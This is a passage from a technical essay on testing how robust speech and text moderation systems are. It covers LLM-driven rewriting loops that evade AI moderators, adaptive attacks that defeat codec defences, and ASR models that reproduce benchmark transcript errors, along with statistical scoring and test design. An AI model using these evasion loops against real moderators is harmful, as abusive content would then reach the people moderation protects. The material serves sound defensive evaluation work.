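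Most of the increase came in the early rounds, but each round contains many attempts. An average group has 22 posts, so over twelve rounds the evader receives more than 260 verdicts, each with a reason. A player who is occasionally muted gets far less feedback. The results reflect what an organised group could do with free access to the moderator, and even such a group might not receive reasons.

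The success rate also depends heavily on the model that rewrites the posts. The main test used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for everything except moderation. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, DeepSeek succeeded with 73.0% of posts, Qwen3-32B with 39.9% and GPT-5.5 with 12.3%. Since 37.1% of the posts got past Gemini without any rewriting, Qwen3-32B barely helped and GPT-5.5 made the posts less likely to get through. GPT-5.5 mostly refused, gave a warning or produced a harmless version. A low success rate may therefore reflect an unsuitable rewriting model rather than a robust moderator.

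Some of the rewrites also worked on moderators that the loop had never queried. Jian and colleagues took rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini and tried them on the other two, where 49% to 55% succeeded. That is 14 to 21 percentage points more than the original posts against the same moderators. An evader who practises on a copy or a similar product can therefore improve their chances, but less than by practising on the real target.

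Whether people would understand the rewrites is less certain. Human reviewers checked 438 that had passed a moderator. They recognised the harmful meaning in 84% of those that the automatic score accepted and 77% of those that it rejected. The researchers call their success rates a conservative lower bound, but the reviewers' results don't guarantee that. If the same percentages hold for the seven moderators in the table, the true average success rate could be from 67% to 82%. Like MTAM's main experiment, the benchmark contains no harmless examples, so it doesn't measure how often moderators wrongly flag harmless speech.

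### What carries over to speech

The advantage of choosing and improving attempts should carry over to speech, but the success rates may not. Many disguises in text depend on how a word looks, and reading the text aloud removes them. In Chinese, for example, a writer can replace a character with another that sounds the same, but when the sentence is spoken, a speech recogniser may well write down the original word. Coded expressions and metaphors remain when the text is spoken, and a transcript-based system would pass them on to its text classifier. Jian and colleagues don't report success by type of disguise, so it isn't clear how much of the 80.3% success rate would carry over.

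Speech also makes each attempt harder to judge. People never say a sentence exactly the same way twice, and a changed verdict may come from background noise. Teammates don't have the original to compare against, whereas the scoring model in the text test did.

Evasion may be easier in speech than in text in one respect, because a voice effect applies to everything the speaker says afterwards, while someone evading a text filter has to rewrite every message. A single success can therefore lead to the long run of escapes in the earlier calculation, until the platform changes its system.

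A direct test would have volunteers try to evade a speech moderation system over several sessions, with the same feedback that real players get. It would measure how quickly people learn from warnings, which neither a fixed set of clips nor a loop with hundreds of verdicts can do.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows about it

Developers can also try to remove an attack from the sound before the recogniser receives it. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested neural audio codecs for this purpose. A neural codec is a network that compresses speech into a series of codes and then rebuilds the sound. The first code gives a rough version, and each later code describes part of what is still missing:

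new remainder = old remainder − closest available code

A codec that uses few codes discards fine detail, which may include the small changes an attacker has added. It also damages the speech if it uses too few codes, and it preserves the attack along with the speech if it uses many.

The attacks had full access to a recogniser and added a small, calculated disturbance to clear audiobook recordings. These are the word error rates when the attack ignored the codec:

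| Defence | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

All three neural codecs removed most of the attack's damage to Whisper's accuracy. Whisper's error rate without an attack was 5.3%. The older codecs, MP3 and Opus, helped Whisper less and made wav2vec 2.0 less accurate than it was with no defence, probably because strong compression also degraded the speech.

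The researchers then designed the attack to take the codec into account. This is difficult because the codec works a little like rounding. Since 2.3 and 2.4 both round to 2, a tiny change usually has no effect on the result, so the attack can't calculate which way to change the audio. A common workaround is to ignore the rounding when calculating the direction. The neural codecs still looked excellent against this attack. Whisper's error rate was about 7%, compared with 77% without a defence at the same disturbance level.

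A better attack replaced the codec's rounding with a smooth blend of nearby codes while searching for a disturbance, but the final test still used the real codec. This attack caused substantially more errors when the codec used few or a moderate number of codes, and largely removed the apparent advantage of moderate compression. The codecs had seemed so strong partly because the earlier attack couldn't search effectively.

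These results cover small disturbances, not voice effects, and they measure transcription by two fairly small recognisers, not moderation.

In general, whoever tests a defence should know it is there. That knowledge isn't enough, because the first workaround also took the codec into account and still gave a misleading result. Prescott and colleagues discovered the problem by measuring each attack's progress towards its goal, which showed that the weaker one had made very little. Likewise, when a developer retrains a system on altered speech, the tester should know which alterations the developer used and be free to try others.

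## How should a robustness test be scored?

A tester can run all the right attacks and still publish a misleading score, because every rate depends on which clips the tester counts.

### Clips missed from the start

In MTAM, Gladia caught 60 of 100 unaltered sexual clips. Wang and colleagues then added noise to those 60, and Gladia missed one. Its error finding rate was therefore 1.7%, which is correct and sounds excellent. But if the 40 clips that Gladia missed at first also get through with noise, 41 of the 100 pass. The two figures are linked by

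overall recall under alteration = recall before × (1 − error finding rate) + (1 − recall before) × recovery rate

The recovery rate is the share of initially missed clips that the system flags after the alteration. It can be above zero because the alteration may push a borderline clip over the threshold. MTAM never altered the clips that a product had missed, so a recovery rate of zero is an assumption. Gladia's overall recall is 0.60 × 0.983, or 59%, under that assumption and would be 63% with a recovery rate of 10%.

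The error finding rate can even rank the worse of two products first. When the researchers changed the speed of English sexual clips, the rate was 1.7% for Gladia and 2.0% for AssemblyAI. But AssemblyAI had caught 99 of the 100 unaltered clips, so it would still catch about 97 at the new speed, compared with 59 for Gladia.

The error finding rate is still useful to a developer because it separates errors caused by the alteration from the system's other errors. A platform also needs the overall recall. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a study of attacks on classifiers, reports accuracy before and after the attack, along with the attack's success rate on inputs the classifier first got right. Speech moderation tests could easily report equivalent figures.

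### How many clips is a rate based on?

Tencent's spam results in MTAM seem to come from 13 clips per alteration, not the 33 listed. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a simple check for such mismatches, designed for averages in psychology papers, that also works for percentages. The reader multiplies the reported percentage by the stated number of clips, rounds to the nearest whole clip, and converts back to a percentage. If the result differs from the reported percentage, either that percentage or the number of clips is wrong.

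Tencent's results on sexual clips fail the check too. The paper lists 53 clips and reports that 21.2% of them got through with added noise. But 11 of 53 is 20.8% and 12 of 53 is 22.6%, so no whole number of clips gives 21.2%. Seven of 33 is 21.2%, and the rest of the column also fits 33 clips if the speed and pitch tests used two versions of each clip. Nextdata's results on sexual clips fit 30 clips, but the paper lists 97.

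The smaller numbers are inferred. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) warns that the check depends on knowing the right sample size and how the researchers rounded. A mismatch could also have more than one cause, since the team may have tested only some of the clips, or the list of clip numbers may contain errors.

The number of clips matters because a small sample can give a rate far from the true one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for small numbers of trials:

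centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of clips and z is 1.96. Three of Tencent's spam rates are 23.1%, which is 3 of 13 clips if the inferred clip count is right. The centre is then 29% and the half-width 21 points, so the interval runs from 8% to 50%. Tencent's product could be fairly robust to noise, or it could miss half of the noisy spam.

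| Clips missed | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 13 | 23% | 8% to 50% |
| 23 of 100 | 23% | 16% to 32% |
| 230 of 1,000 | 23% | 20% to 26% |
| 0 of 13 | 0% | 0% to 23% |
| 13 of 13 | 100% | 77% to 100% |

The more familiar textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails in the last two rows, where it shrinks to a single point. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that this implies certainty just because nothing happened. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the textbook and Wilson intervals on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well at every sample size they tried.

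Both intervals assume that the clips are independent, but errors tend to cluster by speaker. For equal numbers of clips per speaker, a common correction is

effective number of clips = clips / (1 + (clips per speaker − 1) × correlation)

If a test uses 50 clips from each of 20 speakers, and results from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 clips carry about as much information as 169 independent ones. Adding speakers would help much more than adding clips per speaker. For small tests with this kind of grouping, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals.

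Two products are easier to compare if both are tested on the same clips. A difficult clip then tends to count against both, so the difference between their rates is less noisy than either rate alone.

### Is the altered clip still a violation?

A miss should count against a system only if the clip still breaks the rule after the alteration. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) checked this for text in *TaeBench*. They ran 25 automated attack methods on toxic comments and tweets, and collected 936,742 altered texts that fooled at least one of their own classifiers. In one, the attack changed "idiots" to "organisations" and their "stupidity" to "achievements". A moderation system would be right to allow the altered sentence, but a test that didn't check whether it was still toxic would record a miss.

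The researchers kept 264,672 of the texts, or 28%. About 461,000 of the others were removed as exact duplicates, not because they were invalid. Human annotators judged samples of 200 texts at each stage and found that 88.5% were still toxic in the original collection and 94.2% in the final one.

Even the smaller problem can distort a score. Suppose a system lets through 300 of 1,000 altered texts, for an apparent miss rate of 30%. If 110 of those 300 no longer break a rule, the true miss rate is 190 of 890, or 21%.

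Leaving the check to software creates a different problem, because it can discard texts that are still toxic. The last filter in TaeBench kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic, and it removed about 137,000 texts. The human samples suggest that the collection contained roughly 353,000 toxic texts before this step and 249,000 after it, so about three quarters of the removed texts were still toxic. Some of the disguises that work against the systems the benchmark was meant to test had probably also evaded these two models.

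*MixedTruth* (2026), which tests detectors of synthetic audio, counts an evasion as valid only if it meets several conditions. It measures how much of the content survives by transcribing the attacked clip with a speech recogniser. That may suit its purpose, but the same check would be circular in a test of speech moderation. The clips that best defeat a transcript-based system are often the ones that recognisers can't transcribe, so the check would reject them.

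Speech recognition accuracy is also a poor guide to how well people understand speech. In *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026), listeners rated four voice disguises from the VoicePrivacy Challenge. The disguise with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, was the hardest for people to understand, with an intelligibility score of 70%. The easiest to understand scored 85% but had a higher word error rate, 5.9%. The two measures used different material, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) also found a mismatch when the speed of speech changed, and advises caution about using Whisper in place of listeners.

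Audio-language models aren't a safe substitute for human listeners either. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared one with people on 57 deliberately damaged recordings. People detected the loss of clarity in 71% of recordings with a mismatched sampling rate, and the model detected it in none. There were at most ten recordings for each kind of damage, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

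Listeners should decide which clips count toward the score, without knowing whether a clip was altered or what the system decided. Each listener would hear only one version of a sentence, write down the words and then say what the speaker meant. Unaltered clips mixed in at random would show how well the same listeners understand ordinary speech. De Oliveira and colleagues asked listeners to mark what they couldn't understand, which gives cleaner data than forcing them to guess. They also balanced the average noise level across participants.

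The result depends on what listeners are asked. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) looks at distorted commands that software recognised but people had reported hearing as meaningless noise. It examines whether more sensitive tests would show that people understand more than they report. A player who can't write down every word of a threat may still know that it was a threat. A moderation test should therefore score whether listeners understood the meaning, and keep their transcripts to show which words they missed.

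The tester also needs an intelligibility threshold, chosen before seeing the system's results. A reasonable one would count a clip if at least 80% of listeners understood the violation. Five listeners per clip are too few to apply this threshold accurately. A clip that 80% of people can understand would reach it only 74% of the time, and a clip that half of people can understand would still reach it 19% of the time. More listeners would reduce such mistakes and needn't cost much. The study of voice disguises collected 16,168 ratings for €371, though judging abuse would need more care and probably more money.

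After the listening test, the miss rate should be the number of understood clips that the system missed, divided by all understood clips. MixedTruth's valid evasion rate divides by every attack launched, so adding a thousand unintelligible clips would make a moderation system look more robust.

### False positives under the same distortions

A system can look robust just because it flags almost everything, as Zhu and colleagues' results on altered Wikipedia comments show:

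| | Toxic texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.9% | 60.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| Detoxify | 36.2% | 81.3% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 3.5% |

NeMo Guardrails had the lowest miss rate, but it flagged most of the harmless texts. These products have changed since, and the harmless texts were unusually hard because the researchers had altered them until another classifier wrongly flagged them. Even so, the table shows why a score should include the false-alarm rate as well as the miss rate.

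Retraining creates the same trade-off. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small language model DistilBERT on altered toxic texts, its miss rate fell from 75% to 15%, but its false positive rate on altered harmless texts rose from 56% to 75%. When they added an equal number of altered harmless texts to the training data, the false positive rate fell to 53%, with a miss rate of 16%. The model had apparently learned to treat some signs of alteration as signs of toxicity, and the harmless examples corrected this. MTAM's retrained voice model also produced more false positives and might benefit from more harmless examples too.

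To compare speech moderation systems fairly, a tester can set each system's threshold so that it flags 1% of ordinary harmless speech, then measure recall, the share of harmful speech it flags. Setting the threshold accurately takes a lot of harmless speech. If a system flags 10 of 1,000 harmless clips, the 95% Wilson interval for its false positive rate is 0.5% to 1.8%, so one system could produce over three times as many false alarms as another that also flagged 10 clips.

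The test should also include harmless clips that are easy to mistake for violations, such as friendly teasing, a player reporting what someone else said, and innocent words that sound like insults. These clips need the same distortions at the same strengths as the violating clips. Otherwise a system could score well by flagging any metallic voice. Their results should go in a separate column, because mixing them with ordinary speech would produce an unrealistic false positive rate.

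*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives similar advice for machine learning in general. It recommends reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs, because a defence that damages ordinary performance may not be worth having where attacks are rare.

### One threshold for every condition

Once the tester has set the threshold, it must stay the same for noise, echo and every other condition. A platform doesn't have labelled recordings from each player's room, so a tester who picks the best threshold for each condition is measuring a system that no platform could deploy.

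An equal error rate uses a new threshold for each dataset, so it can make a detector look usable when it would fail with a fixed threshold. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured this for a detector of synthetic speech. Its equal error rate was 0.21% on the dataset where they set its threshold and 11.2% on a second dataset, In-the-Wild. With the original threshold, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in the second dataset and accepted only 0.3% of the synthetic speech. It still ranked the clips fairly well, but their scores had shifted.

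Audio researchers commonly score a detector using a separate threshold for each test condition. For example, *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses the equal error rate as its main measure, which sets the threshold at each noise level so that the false-positive and false-negative rates are equal. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing audio deepfake detectors, instead applies a single threshold to every dataset, because separate thresholds give over-optimistic results.

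Correcting the threshold automatically from unlabelled audio can fail when the classes are imbalanced. Zhou and Wang tried seven corrections. One treated the highest-scoring quarter of clips as genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter as synthetic, and set a new boundary between them. On In-the-Wild, it cut the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. On another dataset, where 96% of the clips were synthetic, it made the detector accept every clip. Moderation has a similar imbalance in the other direction. If 3% of clips are violations, most of the highest-scoring quarter must be harmless, so a correction that labels them all as violations would be wrong about most of them.

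If a product adjusts its own threshold for noise or language, the tester should leave that feature on. The feature then has to work from the audio alone, as it would in use, and the test includes any mistakes it makes.

### Severity curves

A severity curve, which plots recall at several strengths of the same distortion, shows more about when a system starts to fail than a single result does. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) prepared noise at four levels and room echo at three, and matched the echoed clips to the originals in length and loudness. Without matched loudness, the effect of a change in volume could be mistaken for an effect of echo. The paper reports results for only one moderate level of each distortion, which is enough for its question about benchmark tuning but wouldn't be enough for a moderation test.

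The curve is most useful beside the listeners' results, as in this invented example:

| Strength of distortion | Listeners who understand | Recall, system A | Recall, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 65% | 60% |
| Mild | 96% | 62% | 55% |
| Medium | 88% | 25% | 50% |
| Strong | 55% | 20% | 10% |
| Very strong | 20% | 8% | 5% |

Both systems average 36% recall, and A is better at four of the five distortion levels. But an evader would choose medium distortion, where most teammates still understand the speech and A catches only half as much as B. The useful summary is the lowest recall at any distortion level that meets an 80% intelligibility threshold, which is 25% for A and 50% for B.

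The tester should also report the false positive rate at each distortion strength, with the threshold fixed. If B's recall stays high at medium distortion only because B flags a tenth of harmless speech at that strength, its advantage may disappear.

### Worst-group recall

An average across speakers can hide a group for whom the system barely works. Suppose 90% of violations come from a group of speakers with 65% recall, and 10% from a group with 25% recall. Overall recall is 61%. An update that raises recall to 68% for the first group and lowers it to 15% for the second raises overall recall to about 63%, so a developer who tracks only the average would count it as progress.

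Worst-group recall is the lowest recall of any group tested. Testers can define groups by accent, language, age or device, or by combinations such as one accent in noise. They should also report the highest false positive rate of any group, since a system can miss abuse in one group and flag ordinary speech in another.

The more groups a test compares, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. With 20 groups of 50 violations each and a true recall of 61% in every group, the lowest observed recall would typically be about 48%. Reporting an interval for each group makes this uncertainty easier to see, and a second sample from the apparently worst group can show whether its recall is really lower. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. It also applies one threshold, set in advance,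 to women, men and both together.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can reduce the differences between groups. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) compares six ways of setting thresholds for a detector of synthetic speech, including separate ones for women and men. It notes that changing the threshold does not change the detector's scores. If a system gives abuse and banter in some accent nearly the same scores, no threshold can separate them. A platform would also need to know each speaker's group, and guessing it from the voice would add errors.

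### Delay before detection

Recall is the same whether a system catches a threat after five seconds or after an hour, but the target experiences the two differently. Tests on whole conversations should therefore measure the time from the start of the first violation to the system's first correct flag and, separately, the time from that same start to any warning or mute.

The average detection delay is a poor summary because it leaves out violations that are never detected. Suppose a system catches five of ten abusive players after one minute and misses the other five during an hour of play. If an update catches those five after 30 minutes, the average delay rises from one minute to 15.5 minutes, although the system has improved. Reporting the share of offenders caught within one minute, five minutes and an hour avoids this problem. In the example, the update leaves the one-minute and five-minute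 shares at 50% and raises the one-hour share from 50% to 100%.

The time limits should depend on the harm. A scam can succeed in a single call, and a sexual remark to a child does harm the first time, whereas a platform may tolerate a short delay in stopping someone who swears throughout a match. Testers should run the same sessions with and without alterations, because an alteration that lowers per-clip recall only slightly may delay the first flag by several minutes if the player rarely speaks.

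## What would a representative test environment contain?

A game studio could start testing its voice moderation with public datasets, but each leaves out something important. MTAM includes deliberate alterations but not the effects of microphones. The noise benchmarks capture the acoustics of real rooms, without any abusive speech. Roblox's recordings contain real abuse but don't identify which speakers were trying to evade moderation.

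A representative test needs two collections of audio. The first comes from staged sessions in which volunteers play the game together and break the rules on purpose, so the tester knows what each person said and who was trying to evade the system. The second is a random sample of the platform's real traffic, which the tester uses to measure how often the system flags harmless speech. The sample also shows how common violations are, which staged sessions can't show because the volunteers are asked to break the rules.

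### Speakers who agree to say terrible things

The volunteers should match the platform's users in accent, age and language, since error rates differ so much between groups. They also have to agree to say abusive things in a recording that could identify them.

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tests how speech models respond to dangerous requests and stereotypes in five languages. Fifty-two researchers from seven institutions recorded themselves reading such material aloud. Each received 30 to 40 prompts and could skip any of them. The team asked separately for permission to publish the recordings, and only half of the participants agreed, which cut the collection from 6,118 entries to 3,414.

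The team also surveyed the participants, and the published percentages are consistent with 39 replies. About 62% said they would be uncomfortable releasing a recording of themselves saying something harmful. The same share were worried, or probably worried, that someone would recognise their voice and connect it with the material. 79% felt, or probably felt, more responsible for speaking harmful words than for writing them. The participants were unpaid researchers in speech and AI safety who understood the purpose, so a studio's players may feel differently.

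Almost half of those surveyed wanted software to disguise their voices. That would spoil a moderation test, because the disguises in the VoicePrivacy Challenge removed much of the emotion and changed the sound that an audio classifier has to judge. It is better to keep the recordings private and have developers submit their models to be tested on them. Savoldi and colleagues suggest a service that would do this, but they had no funding to run one. Such a service would also stop developers from training on the test recordings.

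Children need more protection. According to slides on the National Academies website, COPPA, the US children's privacy law, treats a voice clip on its own as personal information. A studio could ask parents for permission to record ordinary play and measure how often the system flags children's harmless speech. It shouldn't ask children to act out abuse, so recall on children's violations has to be measured on the platform's own traffic, labelled by its moderators.

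### Recorded or synthetic voices?

Synthetic voices avoid most of these problems because nobody has to say a slur, but the results may not match those for real people.

RedVox compared native and non-native speakers of English in its full collection and found a negligible or statistically insignificant difference for five of the eight models. An earlier study with synthetic accents had reported strong effects, but synthetic accents may exaggerate the features that confuse a model. The RedVox comparison doesn't show that accents are harmless, because only 18 people recorded English, the non-native speakers among them were proficient, and the researchers warn that the sample was too small to detect modest differences.

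Synthetic speech is still best kept for quick checks of updates. To find out how far to trust it, a tester can have volunteers record a few hundred of the synthetic sentences and compare the system's recall on the recorded and synthetic versions. If recall differs much, the synthetic results need a warning.

RedVox is also limited as a model for moderation tests. Its voices are real, but the participants read prepared text one item at a time, and nobody answered them.

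### Scripts, conversations and harmless speech that sounds bad

A tester needs both scripted and spontaneous speech. With a script, people with different accents say the same words, so a difference in recall can't come from the wording. Spontaneous speech adds the interruptions, laughter and abandoned sentences of a real match. Appen, a company that sells speech data, found that conversation was substantially harder for speech recognisers than scripted reading.

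Spontaneous abuse is hard to arrange. Testers can give volunteers a role and an aim, such as blaming a teammate for a lost round, and let them choose the words. Everyone in the session has to agree beforehand, and anyone can stop it. Annotators then label what the volunteers said, since some will be more polite than the role requires.

The recordings should cover whole matches, because the same insult can be bullying after an argument and banter after a joke. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested whether AutoMod, the tool Twitch streamers use to filter text chat, considers context. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless messages. They conclude that AutoMod ignores the conversation, but the evidence is weak because the harmless messages were unrelated and gave no reason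 for a different verdict. A voice test could place the same recorded insult after friendly teasing and after a quarrel, in sessions where the platform's rules call for different verdicts.

Choosing harmless speech for the test requires the same care. Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate sense. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive terms and had a language model use them in inoffensive sentences, some educational and some empowering. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest, but only 16% of the harmless messages in the main test. Spoken equivalents include a player asking what a slur means and a streamer reading out a hateful message to condemn it.

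### The path from microphone to clip

The rest of the environment reproduces what happens to the sound before a model receives it.

| Part | What the tester sets up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | The phones, consoles, laptops and headsets that users own, including cheap ones | A laptop across the room picks up far more echo than a headset |
| Rooms | Bedrooms, kitchens and shared living rooms, with simulated rooms to fill the gaps | Distance and noise together can cause many more errors than either alone |
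| Game sound | The studio's own game, playing through loudspeakers as well as headsets | A threat from a game character can reach the player's microphone |
| Other talkers | Teammates who interrupt, siblings in the room, a television | The system may lose the abusive voice or blame the wrong player |
| Audio processing | The platform's own noise suppression, compression and simulated network losses | Noise suppression can damage words that people would have understood |
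| Live streaming | Sound sent at normal speed and cut into clips by the platform's own software | The system has to decide before it receives the rest of the conversation |

Uploading finished files to a moderation service, as Wang and colleagues did for MTAM, skips the last two rows. Cutting alone can matter a lot. If a system cuts speech every 15 seconds regardless of pauses, a three-second insult that starts at a random moment has a 20% chance of falling across a cut, and a ten-second threat has a 67% chance. A tester should therefore play each session several times with slightly different starting points, because the position of a single cut could decide whether the system catches a threat.

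### Evaders who learn

The evaders in the test should receive feedback, because real ones do. A tester could divide volunteers into three groups, with one getting no feedback, one getting the platform's usual warnings and mutes, and one getting an immediate verdict on every clip. Comparing the groups would show how much each kind of feedback helps evaders. A platform could then weigh that help against the deterrent effect of prompt warnings.

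Volunteers should earn a bonus only when their teammates understand a violation and the system misses it. Another group should break the rules without disguising anything, because the system also misses some ordinary insults.

The tester can separate skill from luck by asking each volunteer to repeat a favourite method in a later session. If the system misses at least nine of ten violations that people understood, the method probably works. Against a system with 61% recall, luck alone would produce that result about once in 740 tries.

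How precisely the tester can estimate the share of people who find a reliable evasion method depends mainly on the number of volunteers. With 40 volunteers in a group, the estimate is accurate to within about 15 percentage points, however many clips each one records. The tester should publish success rates by type of alteration, give the details to the developer and keep the recordings private.

### How many clips?

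The usual formula for the number of clips needed to estimate a rate is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate, d is the acceptable error and z is again 1.96. To estimate an expected recall of 61% to within 5 percentage points, the tester needs 3.84 × 0.61 × 0.39 / 0.05², or about 366 violating clips.

If 3% of clips in the traffic are violations, someone has to label about 12,200 randomly chosen clips to find those 366 violations. At 15 seconds each, that is a manageable 51 hours of audio. The same sample contains about 11,800 harmless clips, enough to estimate a 1% false positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points. If the violation rate were 0.3%, finding 366 violations would take about 122,000 clips, or 508 hours.

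However, a random sample gives little information about small groups. If 5% of the violations come from speakers with a particular accent, only about 18 of the 366 violating clips will have that accent. The tester has to record those groups on purpose, and covering every combination of conditions takes many more clips. Suppose the test covers five accents, four noise levels (including quiet) and six kinds of distortion (including none). That makes 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 combinations, and 366 violating clips for each comes to about 44,000.

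Software can add noise and distortion to existing recordings, so the volunteers need to record only 1,830 violations, 366 per accent. But people raise their voices in a noisy room, so some recordings should be made in real noise. Listeners still have to check that the altered clips can be understood. If ten people check each of the 44,000 clips, they will hear abuse about 440,000 times in total.

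#### Choosing a subset

A smaller design includes every pair of settings at least once. Thirty combinations are enough, because each of the six distortions must be paired with each of the five accents, and the tester can rotate the noise levels through those 30. This requires about 11,000 violating clips. But it leaves out 90 combinations, any of which could cause far more errors than its settings do separately, as distance and babble did together in the VOiCES recordings.

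A better choice is to test everything lightly and then concentrate on the trouble spots:

1. Test undistorted speech at the most common noise level with 366 violating clips for each accent. These five combinations affect the most people.
2. Test the other 115 combinations with 30 violating clips each.
3. Test the ten worst of those again with 366 new clips each, since some will have looked bad by chance.

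| Design | Combinations tested | Violating clips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination in full | 120 | 43,920 | Cost, and the listeners' exposure to abuse |
| Every pair of settings | 30 | 10,980 | Never tries 90 combinations |
| Light test, then follow-up | 120 | 8,940 | Misses small drops in recall |

With 30 clips per combination, the system would typically flag 18 if its recall were 61% and six if it were 20%. The light test will usually detect a drop that large, but it can't reliably distinguish 61% from 50%. The tester can also add combinations to the third step because they are common or because evaders chose them in the staged sessions.

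#### Speakers matter more than clips

All these figures depend on the clips being independent, which they aren't. GamesBeat's *How Rec Room reduced toxicity in player voice chat by 70%* reports that a very small share of players on the social gaming platform Rec Room caused more than half of the violations. A random sample of violations could therefore consist largely of a few people's voices.

If results from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the tester needs 103 speakers per accent with five violating clips each, or 60 speakers with 15 each, to match the precision of 366 independent clips. With fewer than 37 speakers per accent, no number of clips is enough. Testing five accents would take at least 300 people at 60 per accent, about six times the number who recorded RedVox. A studio with a smaller budget should test fewer accents with enough speakers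 for each, or accept a wider margin of error and report it.

Most of the money goes to people, and processing is cheap by comparison. At the $0.40 an hour listed in the National Academies slides, transcribing all 44,000 clips would cost about $73.

### Why public recordings make poor tests

Adding noise or voice effects to a public collection of speech would save money, but developers have the same recordings, and their models may have adapted to them.

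*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* looked for benchmark optimisation in 11 open speech recognisers, mostly using VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches whose official transcripts contain mistakes. For example, a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President" and the transcript has only "Mr President". A recogniser that follows the sound should include "Thank you", although the benchmark will count that as an error. The study found 1,113 such places by looking for points where several other recognisers disagreed with the transcript in the same way.

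The six recognisers with the best scores on VoxPopuli reproduced the mistaken transcript in 18% to 30% of these places. Those with a word error rate of 6.5% or more did so in at most 10%. The high-scoring recognisers had apparently learned patterns specific to the benchmark's transcripts, as well as the language.

The researchers then investigated what triggered the copying. Synthetic copies of the benchmark speakers' voices also triggered it. It weakened for many models when an unfamiliar voice read the same words, and often when the voice belonged to a speaker in parliamentary recordings made in June 2026, after the models were trained. The models were responding to features of the recordings, such as the voice, and not just to the sentence.

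Added noise stopped the copying in some models, but others continued under both noise and echo. A distorted public recording may therefore still contain enough clues for a recogniser to produce the expected transcript. The test would then overstate how well the recogniser handles noise, because it had partly guessed the words from the benchmark.

The mistakes cover only about 3% of the words, so copying 30% of them improves the word error rate by roughly one percentage point. That can change the order of models with error rates between 5% and 7%, but it can't hide a jump to 40% in heavy noise. The study measured transcription, and nobody has published a similar check of moderation models, though these models could learn comparable shortcuts, such as which voices in a public dataset tend to belong to toxic clips.

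Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes one response. The company runs a public ranking of speech recognisers, and in May 2026 it added about 30 hours of private test recordings, read and conversational, with American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents. Developers submit a model, and Hugging Face runs the test. It publishes averages for groups of recordings but not scores for individual sets, so that developers can't tune a model to one accent or supplier.

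A test can be unfair even when its data is private. The two companies that supplied the recordings also sell training data, and Hugging Face acknowledges that training on similar data could give their customers an advantage. It excludes the private sets from the main ranking by default.

Hiding the score for each accent is also a problem for moderation, because it matters how well a system handles the group it serves worst. Ayllon and colleagues recommend publishing a profile of separate results instead of one overall score. An independent tester could publish results by accent and replace some of the recordings before each new round, so that a developer who tuned a system to the last round would gain little in the next.

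### Testing a live service from outside

A staged test with private recordings shows how a system performs when its developer cooperates. Outsiders can also test a system without permission, and Shukla and colleagues' audit of Twitch shows how much they can learn that way.

The team needed a service with moderation tools advanced enough to be worth testing, where they could post hateful messages without anyone else reading them. Of the 43 large platforms they surveyed, only Twitch and Reddit were suitable. On Twitch, they created streaming channels that only the team could view and set the filters for discrimination and slurs to maximum. One automated account sent messages, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third received notices of blocked messages with the reasons. The team collected more than 107,000 messages from four datasets of hateful and harmless text, and sent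 about 300,000 messages in all between December 2024 and January 2025.

AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. On two datasets of hate expressed without obvious slurs, it caught 6% and 7%. The researchers then took 110 messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, and AutoMod blocked every one. This follow-up is the most useful part of the method because it changed one thing at a time and showed what the filter relied on. The 22% figure depends on the mix of datasets and on how their annotators defined hate, and it doesn't estimate what share of real hate on Twitch gets through.

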